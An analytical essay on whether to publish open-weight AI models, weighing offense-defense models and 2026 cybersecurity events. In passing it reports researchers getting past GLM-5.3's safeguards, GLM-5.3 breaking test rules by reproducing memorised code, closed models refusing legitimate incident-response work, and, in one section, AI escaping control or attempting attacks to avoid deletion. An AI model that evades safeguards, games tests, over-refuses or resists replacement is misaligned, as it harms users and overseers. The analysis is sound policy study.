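The units of welfare are arbitrary, so only the comparison between policies matters. Each policy is best under some combination of inputs, so the structure of the argument alone can't settle whether to publish. The share of combinations in which a policy is best is not the probability that it is best. When Commey allowed the inputs to vary more widely, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%.

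Whether controlled access was best depended more on opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% where it was in the highest quarter. For the speed of finding substitutes, the share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest.

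The ordinary benefits of openness also mattered a great deal. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of combinations when those benefits were smallest and in 6.5% when they were largest. Two people could therefore agree about how criminals and defenders would use a model and still disagree about publishing it because one cares more about privacy or competition.

Safeguarded open weights do surprisingly well, given that people can remove the safeguards. For his starting values, Commey assumes that the safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders. Narayanan and colleagues offer some support for the 62% figure, arguing that ordinary people use finished products and don't have the time or expertise to tinker with a model. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, and then an amateur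 only has to download a different file. If that file is easy to find and run, 62% is much too high.

### Which of these numbers could anyone measure?

Commey's equations leave out several things that could change the ranking. They assume that attackers and defenders search for substitutes independently and at a constant rate, so they can't represent a leak that supplies everyone on the same day. They also assume that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that defenders' work never helps attackers, although a patch can show attackers where to look. The social cost of a catastrophe is an input, so the equations can't be used to work out how much weight to give one. They cover what people do with a model but don't separately account for agents that act against their own users.

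He lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to use in a release decision. Companies could measure some of them, such as how long defenders take to get a usable model and how long they then need to put a working fix in place. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a usable model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run its Kimi K3 model, so a small hospital may be able to download it but not use it.

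Providers could also count how often their closed models refuse legitimate defensive work. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. This is good evidence that open weights can help a defender when closed models refuse. But Commey notes that this was a single incident with no controlled comparison, and that providers could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode.

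Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and criminal gangs, rarely disclose how quickly they find substitutes, so this is harder to learn. Tests of how far open models trail closed ones help only partly, because a gang may steal or buy access to a closed model long before an equivalent open one is published, or may be unable to run the open one afterward.

The opportunists may be the hardest to measure, because that requires estimating how many people would attack only because a capable model was free, and how much damage they would do. Developers rarely make such an estimate possible. Zhang found that their tests routinely leave the imagined attacker vague, and proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. Otherwise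 two labs can disagree about whether the same model is safe simply because one had a teenager in mind and the other a foreign army.

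## When is it enough for defenders to outnumber attackers?

Releasing a model may help many new criminals and still do good if enough people are working against them. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that this is true of hacking in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Defenders far outnumber attackers, he writes, and own far more GPUs, the chips that run AI. They also control the software and machines under attack, so they can use AI to check a program for flaws before anyone else sees it.

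He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants, as penetration tests show, so AI can't add much to its chances. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

But defenders already outnumber those skilled teams, and the teams still get in, so numbers have not been enough so far. The argument has to be that AI will let defenders use their numbers better. Saxe seems to accept this, since he says the outcome depends on who adopts the new capabilities, how, and how fast. Much of the work he wants done is dull, such as taking administrators' login pages off the open internet, updating old software with known flaws, and removing access that staff accounts don't need.

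His argument also supports closed models more directly than open ones. He wants companies to offer their best closed models widely and monitor them for abuse, because attackers will avoid a service that watches and blocks them. He grants that stronger American open-weight models could give attackers "more capability in the shadows". He still favors releasing them, mainly because he fears that democracies will otherwise run their servers on models under China's indirect control. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't depend on how many defenders there are.

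### People, chips, models and home ground

Defenders can be ahead in several ways that are easy to mix up. They may have more people, more compute or better models than the attackers, or they may control the environment where the attack takes place.

Of the advantages defenders might have, having more people helps least. Defenders are numerous partly because there is so much to defend, and an engineer at a hospital doesn't guard the water company. Suppose that 1,000 organizations each employ five security staff, and that a gang has ten members. The defenders outnumber the gang 500 to 1 overall, but the gang outnumbers the security staff 2 to 1 at any single organization it attacks.

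Compute is easier to move around. A company with spare chips can choose to search for flaws in thousands of programs that other people wrote. But as in Zuckerberg's argument, an advantage in compute is a reason to think society can survive a model's release, and only indirectly a reason to release it.

A better model may find flaws that no number of copies of a weaker one would find, but publishing it ends the defenders' lead.

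Open weights strengthen defenders' control over their own systems more than they strengthen any other defensive advantage. The owner of a system can read its private code, watch its logs and switch it off, and an open-weight model lets the owner's AI do all this without sending the code to another company. But many owners have less control than they seem to. A hospital can't rewrite the software in a scanner it bought, and the manufacturer may have stopped updating it.

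### More effort on both sides

A capable model that everyone can download makes both sides better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out who gains when that happens. They consider software with *N* undiscovered flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find *A* of them and defenders enough to find *D*. If each side's finds are random, the number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't is, on average,

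*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Take a program with 100 flaws, and compare attackers who match the defenders' effort with attackers who can manage only a tenth of it.

| Flaws the defenders find | Flaws only the attackers know, equal effort | Flaws only the attackers know, a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A ten-to-one advantage cuts the attackers' stock of secret flaws tenfold until the defenders have found every flaw, but the stock still rises at first as tools improve. If a new model makes everyone five times as good at finding flaws, and the defenders go from finding 10% of them to 50%, the attackers' stock nearly triples even though the defenders keep their ten-to-one lead. The stock starts to shrink only once the defenders have found more than half the flaws, and from then on every improvement in the tools helps defense.

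The equation doesn't show where in the table today's software falls, so critics can point to the rise in the upper half and advocates to the zeros at the bottom. Zhang cites early polling in which a growing number of experts thought AI may favor attackers in the short term. That would fit the upper half, but a poll is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

The equation leaves out some things that matter for open weights. If both sides search with the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender. This supports the advocates' case, though an attacker can retrain a downloaded model to look where others don't. The equation also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep introducing. Defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared,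 and Saxe's proposal to check software before release would help them do that. Finally, the equation treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, but someone still has to fix it.

The same rise and fall should appear in other kinds of conflict where a defender can hold any point it fully covers and, with enough investment, can cover every point. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap, and a single breakthrough must be enough to do some harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Maginot Line. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany planned its attack to take advantage of the gap. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, the defense might have done better.

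Missile defense probably fails the condition about covering every point, because interceptors get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at. If a ship has 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, one missile gets through on average, and with 100 of each, ten do. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides grow. Outnumbering the attacker still works very well, since with two interceptors for each of the 100 missiles, only one gets through on average. But the extra interceptors have to be on the ship under attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism for later work, so their result doesn't support the claim that defense eventually wins in biology.

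Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that new technology has seldom shifted the balance much, citing conflict death rates, which show no clear trend over the centuries. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that the lack of a trend was interesting, but that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance because they also depend on how often people fight and what they are trying to achieve. If weapons became far more destructive while governments became more reluctant to use them, the death rate could stay flat. The historical record is still a good reason not to assume that every new technology favors attackers.

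### The lowest point of the wall

Whether more defenders help also depends on how their efforts combine. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) noted that a shared benefit is sometimes only as large as the smallest contribution or the largest, though people usually assume it is the sum of all contributions. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this to computer security, using a city's walls as an example. If the citizens build one wall and its strength depends on their combined work, every extra builder can help. If the enemy will attack wherever the wall is lowest, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one excellent builder is enough.

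Protection against a flaw in widely used software can depend on the single best effort. One person with a good model finds the flaw, the vendor fixes it, and everyone who installs the fix is protected from it. This is the strongest argument for giving a model to as many people as possible, because nobody knows in advance who will find the flaw. Ordinary maintenance depends more on the weakest effort. If a hospital relies on ten suppliers, and each independently has a 99% chance of being secure, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are. With 100 suppliers, the chance falls to about 37%. Adding suppliers therefore makes the hospital less secure, even though each one employs defenders.

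Varian also found that people who could help often won't. When only the total effort matters, the person who gains the most for the effort does all the work and everyone else relies on them. Adding people raises the total only if one of them cares more than that person or finds the work easier. When the weakest link matters, adding people who differ from one another makes things worse, because one of them may hardly care.

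In a short extension, he adds an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. Each side divides the cost of a unit of effort by what it would gain from winning, and the side with the lower ratio has the advantage. Suppose a hospital pays $1,000 per unit of effort and values working computers at $10 million, while a gang pays $500 per unit and would collect a $1 million ransom. The hospital's ratio is 0.0001 and the gang's is 0.0005, so the gang gives up. If AI makes effort ten times cheaper for both, the gang still gives up. But if only the gang adopts AI, its ratio falls to 0.00005, and the hospital has to spend all it can and still faces attack.

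That calculation doesn't include the number of other defenders in the world. They help this hospital only if they lower its costs, for example by giving it a tool that does the work for it. People who want open models and people who want to regulate them could both support lowering those costs, and both could support making organizations liable for neglecting basic security. Varian found that liability can get everyone to make a sensible effort when security depends on the weakest link.

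### Harm that only has to happen once

In most of these examples the city or the hospital can recover. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if it couldn't. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom thinks it was luck that there was no easier way.

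He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and at working together. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The danger in the nuclear example comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Billions of peaceful people would have the same batteries and glass, but they couldn't use them to stop an explosion.

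Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was skeptical of the related fear that technology is steadily making small groups more destructive. He had not yet seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking, and he warned that people make bad rules when they reason from extreme cases. He is right to ask for data, but the kind of discovery Bostrom describes could come suddenly, with no trend leading up to it. The remedy is also frightening, because Bostrom says a general defense against such discoveries would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, which is the kind of power that Zuckerberg and Andreessen most want to prevent.

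Less extreme cases show the same problem. If *n* independent attackers each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 independent attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Halving each attacker's chance lowers that only to 39%. To lower it to 1%, defenders have to cut each attacker's chance a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. Even a 1% risk each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years.

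If 1,000 thieves each have a 5% chance of stealing $100,000, they will take about $5 million. Halving their success rate saves about $2.5 million. Victims may be able to recover the remaining losses from their insurers, and everyone can learn from the thefts that succeeded. Stopping half of all attempts is therefore very useful against theft, but not nearly enough against attacks that would destroy a city.

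More defenders lower the risk of catastrophe only by lowering each attacker's chance of success. They can do this very effectively if the attacker must get past them one after another. If an attack must pass seven independent checks and each stops half of the attempts that reach it, fewer than 1% of attempts get through, and the yearly risk in the example falls from 63% to below 1%. Seven checks that work the same way lower the risk much less, because an attack that gets past one may get past them all.

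The calculation can also make the danger look worse than it is, because real attackers aren't independent. Suppose they all rely on the same recipe, which has a 10% chance of working, and each attacker has a 1% chance of success if it does. Each attacker's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 10% instead of 63%. An advocate who thinks that every route to a disaster depends on one bottleneck, such as a rare material, has good reason to be less worried.

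Reducing the number of attackers also helps. Keeping a dangerous tool from nine in ten attackers would cut the risk from 63% to about 10%, the same as making each attacker's chance of success ten times smaller.

### When the attackers are AI systems

An AI system that has escaped control might seem easier to defend against, since people would own nearly everything and the AI very little. This hope depends on an assumption that Paul Christiano (2019) spelled out in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence, to use however they wanted.

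Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group does as well as the AI, people end up with 99% of the influence. This comparison measures resources rather than headcount, which makes sense because software can copy itself. About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the size of such a group depends mostly on how many chips the agents can use.

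Christiano offers this as a premise for other arguments and lists ways it could fail. The most important is that alignment may be hard. People can match an AI's strategy only if they have equally capable AI working for them. If obedient AI is less capable, each of their 99 groups is weaker than the one they face. The hope that a human majority will defeat rogue AI therefore depends on aligning AI without making it much less capable. People are also physically fragile, so an AI can threaten their lives, and they have no equivalent threat to make against it. And if people care less about the distant future than the AI does, they will put less into shaping it. In the comments, Christiano added that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems wise at the time.

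Wei Dai objected there to treating the assumption as true by default. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, and that a common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that a user could give the AI a broader goal, such as making money and keeping it under the user's control. The user would then not need to understand every step, but would have to trust the AI even more.

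The assumption is also about gaining influence, but an AI that is willing to destroy things has other options. Steven Byrnes argued in January 2022 that out-of-control AI would have "asymmetric advantages" over good AI because it could steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and wouldn't have to get people with different goals to agree on a plan. If an AI invests its money well, 99 groups of people can invest theirs the same way, but if it releases a virus, releasing another won't make them any safer.

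Defensive AI would probably have to obey the law. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, the owners of a defensive AI would be liable for what it did, so it might not be allowed to stop a hostile AI if that required, for example, breaking into a stranger's computer where the hostile AI was running. Governments could authorize this, as they authorize the police to enter a house, but they would have to decide on it in advance.

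The same essay gives a reason to expect AI to make attempts while it is still weaker than humanity. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion. Most such attempts would fail, and people could learn from them. But if developers run many such systems, the calculation for 1,000 weak attackers applies to them too.

### Giving everyone a security expert

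Meta's thought experiment, in which everyone has a superintelligent cybersecurity expert, does well on some of these tests. If the experts can find every flaw in a program, they reach the bottom row of the table, where attackers have no secret flaws left, however many attackers there are. Zuckerberg is right about where this could end for software, but he says less about the rise in secret flaws in the middle of the table, which people would have to live through first. And even if AI makes "most" of the world's code secure, as predicted, attackers could still target the rest.

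The essay's best argument is that giving people these capabilities is how society will secure "the long tail of systems", the many small ones that no central team will get to. These are the weakest points in society's defenses, and a few brilliant defenders at a large company can't protect them. People don't always use the tools they have, but a personal agent that works day and night might do the maintenance its owner would have put off. The agent would need deep access to its owner's systems, so this too works only if the agent is aligned with its owner.

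Putting the theory together, a defending majority is enough when:

- defenders can bring their numbers to the place under attack, or one defender's fix protects everyone
- they can cover nearly every weak point, and do so faster than new ones appear
- the least careful defenders do their share, or someone else does it for them
- they finish in time, before attackers use what they have found
- any AI they rely on works for them and is about as capable as the attackers'
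- society can recover from the attacks that succeed

A phone maker that checks its software thoroughly and updates a billion phones automatically comes close to meeting all of these conditions. A hospital with an outdated scanner fails several, however many engineers work elsewhere, though it would probably recover from a break-in. If society couldn't recover from an attack, defenders have to make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that thousands of attempts would probably all fail.

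## What has happened in cybersecurity since capable open models arrived?

Defense should have its best chance of winning in software, where a vendor can send one fix to a billion machines. That claim got its first serious test in 2026. In April, Anthropic had an AI model that could break into modern software by itself, and the company let only chosen defenders use it. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as capable, and by December there was some evidence of what attackers and defenders were doing with such AI.

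### Nearly five months' head start

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in software. Building one is usually much harder than finding the flaw, and for well-protected products it used to take specialists. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that offered up to $3 million in 2024 for a way into Google's Chrome browser, and $5 million to $7 million for a way into the iPhone.

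Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. It withheld the model from sale (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026) and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before criminals had anything as capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, reports that the program found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

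Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best-documented case. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla then credited Mythos with finding 271 bugs dealt with in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high-severity. In April alone, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos had made a real jump in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Better exploit building can help defenders as well as attackers, because maintainers who receive hundreds of bug reports need to know which bugs an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the best proof.

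Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders would still have a head start until somebody published the weights of such a model, when anyone could run it without supervision.

### Measuring the gap

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this delay as time to prepare. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of the delay. It put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

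AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others that normally take a decade of experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. The simulated company also had nobody on duty to notice the attack.

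CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 the same month and found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

Open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. A hospital testing its own network saves as much as a criminal gang does, but the gang can use the savings to attack more victims.

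Open models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. AISI compared open models with closed ones from before Mythos, and it warned that its result didn't indicate whether open models would repeat the jump that followed. A joint test that UK AISI and CAISI published on July 23 shows how large that jump was. The test used 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The best closed models turned an average of 20 flaws into exploits that gave an attacker control, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 turned none into such exploits.

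It did better on the simulated company, where it averaged 17 of the attack's 32 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had turned off those models' safeguards. An ordinary criminal would have faced the safeguards, so the comparison overstates how much more useful a closed model was to him.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already warned in June that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from attackers.

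### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, three weeks after the Kimi K3 results. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had let the model practice finding flaws in controlled environments.

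Z.ai considered the result dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. The plan resembled Glasswing's but was much shorter. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying a weights release for safety reasons. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans software for flaws, which *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described as part of what could make the model a gift to defenders. eWeek reported a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

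Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues got past these protections in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported a similar result from the security firm Irregular, which gave the model a range of offensive tasks and found that it refused none. A skilled team could have trained the refusals away anyway. The weak safeguards matter more because they allow opportunists without that skill to download the model and get its help with an attack.

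How capable GLM-5.3 looks depends on what it is compared with. It succeeded in 12% of attempts to build exploits, and Mythos in 14%, according to Anthropic figures reported by AsiaOne. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it further back, based on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared it with its predecessor and found that its ability to develop exploits had more than doubled in two months, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

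Irregular's results look much less alarming than Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's and Anthropic's findings are compatible, because by October an open model could nearly match the skill that had worried Anthropic in April and still be far behind the best closed model. Defenders with the newest closed model therefore kept a real advantage, but a clinic with old software and no AI still had to worry about what GLM-5.3 could do.

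Between January and May 2026, open models lagged by an average of about four months across all abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. That is shorter than Barry's figure for hacking. The two indexes cover different tests and periods, but they are consistent with open developers catching up more slowly at hacking than at other things.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, and so got right answers by breaking the rules. This fault is minor in a test but more serious in a hospital, where an engineer needs the model to stay within the limits she sets.

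### From a flaw to a fix

After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to fix it and users have to install the fix. AI has sped up these stages by very different amounts.

Pesoli and colleagues break the work down by cost. A project spends *G* on generating reports of possible flaws, *V* on checking which are real, *R* on preparing patches and tests, and *T* on reviewing and releasing them. If there are *N* reports and a share *s* of them describe real flaws, the average cost of a fix is

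(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose a model generates 1,000 vulnerability reports at $50 each, and 20% describe real flaws. Checking costs $200 a report, and patching, reviewing and releasing cost $1,000 for each real flaw. The total is $450,000 for 200 fixes, or $2,250 a fix. If a new model made the search free, the cost would fall only to $2,000 a fix, because checking and fixing account for $400,000 of the total.

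Better reports would save more money, bringing the cost of a fix down to about $1,310 if 80% of them were real. But the project would then have 800 flaws to patch and review instead of 200, four times as much work for the same people. Volunteers maintain a lot of widely used open-source code, and when a company uses a new model to search their project for flaws, nobody automatically provides more people to handle the extra work.

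Mozilla managed because it already had most of the systems it needed. It built its AI bug search on top of existing tools for running tests, removing duplicate reports, tracking bugs and checking patches. Microsoft has such tools too, and in October alone it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

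Elsewhere, fixes have been slow. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in it marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true share may be higher, since maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The ledger also may not cover the same flaws as Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000.

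The backlog weakens Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws. If thousands of known flaws remain unfixed, an attacker with a similar model can find and exploit them.

### The patch gap

Publishing a fix can even put users at greater risk for a few days. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix, and learn that a vulnerability exists, before users receive the version that contains it. The time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users is called the patch gap. Attackers have known about it for years, but few had the skill to exploit it quickly.

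In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. An attacker could have read files on the computer of any user who visited the attacker's web page, even if the user didn't click on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

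The $1,000 is only part of what Ament and colleagues spent. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including the experiments they needed to build a realistic setup. A criminal starting from nothing would face some of that cost, but only once, and could then attack one release after another. The attacks are also worth less than the exclusive, lasting and undetected access that brokers pay millions for, because an attack through the patch gap works only until users update.

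None of the companies that hosted the model for Ament and colleagues, including Z.ai, refused the work, and the work triggered no safeguards. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. A company that hosts an open model can monitor its customers much as Anthropic does, so part of this failure is due to the hosts rather than to the release of the weights.

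The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about another $100,000. They warn against reading much into this, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and they expected the weights of one such candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released in November. Still, the target's own defenses evidently matter a great deal, since the same model with a similar budget succeeded in all six attempts against the other browser.

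Firefox's defenses improved too. The attacks on the most recent versions had all needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The fix should make the next attack of this kind harder for everyone who has the model.

Speed now matters so much because it determines how long users are exposed. If users get a fix *W* days after it becomes public and an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit from it, users are exposed for *W* − *E* days, or not at all if *E* is larger. The table compares GLM-5.3, at its time limit and at its fastest, with a hypothetical team of experts that needs three weeks.

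| Days until users have the fix | Exposure if the attacker needs 21 days | If 2 days | If 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7 days | 26 days | 27.5 days |
| 7 | none | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 | none | none | 12 hours |

Firefox and Chrome both update weekly now. That would be enough against the experts, but it leaves the browsers exposed to GLM-5.3 for most of the week.

Defenders control *W*, however. Ament and colleagues advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. Keeping fixes private won't always help. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed from the compiled program, without seeing Microsoft's source code. Nobody at Epoch AI had tried this with an open model. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

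Browsers are easy to patch because they update themselves, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on a patient monitor. A program like Glasswing benefits such organizations but also puts them at risk. Each flaw it finds in common software ideally leads to a published fix, which gives a hint to anyone attacking machines that haven't installed it. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase.

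### The autumn of 2026

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June many of the AI-made exploits security researchers saw in real attacks were still poor, and that attackers lacked the skill to match their ambitions. By late October, people online were talking about "Black October" after a series of critical flaws became public in popular software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were under strain.

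By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total. If attackers exploited 1.4% of about 50,000 flaws in 2025, that was about 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. But if AI had mainly helped attackers, the share should have risen, and it didn't. The share may still rise, since attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw and victims take longer to notice.

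Counts of break-ins come closer to measuring harm than counts of flaws, which measure how hard people are looking. The most striking count is from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. One attack on a company that stores data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports.

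A breach report records a successful attack, so the Japanese figures depend on both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded. Unless the figures mostly reflect a few large incidents or a change in reporting habits, any help AI gave Japan's defenders that autumn did not cut the success rate fast enough to offset the extra attempts. Nobody has published comparable figures for the damage.

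On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

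The British assessment supports advocates of open models, because it means that the defenses exist. But hospitals and water companies knew about good security practice before 2026 and often neglected it. An attacker who can test every system with little effort will find the ones left unprotected.

These figures miss some of the defenders' successes, because nobody reports a break-in that a patch prevented. Mozilla and Microsoft fixed record numbers of flaws, which attackers can no longer use. Open weights helped directly in at least one emergency, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models had refused to help. That case supports Pesoli and colleagues' view that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies for such tools.

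### How much of this did open weights cause?

The timing fits, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August and the British agency dates the rise in attacks from September. But in the same months, closed models also improved, more people learned to run AI agents, and software makers published a record number of fixes for attackers to study.

The British agency says the attackers used both cheap open models and illicitly resold access to models, which may well include closed ones. If every open model had vanished in September, some of those attackers would have bought more illicit access, and others would have given up. The number in each group is what matters for regulation, and no one has measured it.

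Investigators will find it hard to measure how much open models contribute to cyberattacks, because a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips may leave no record of his requests for them to find. Counting only confirmed cases would therefore underestimate that contribution, while estimating it from the rise in attacks would overestimate it by including the effects of everything else that changed.

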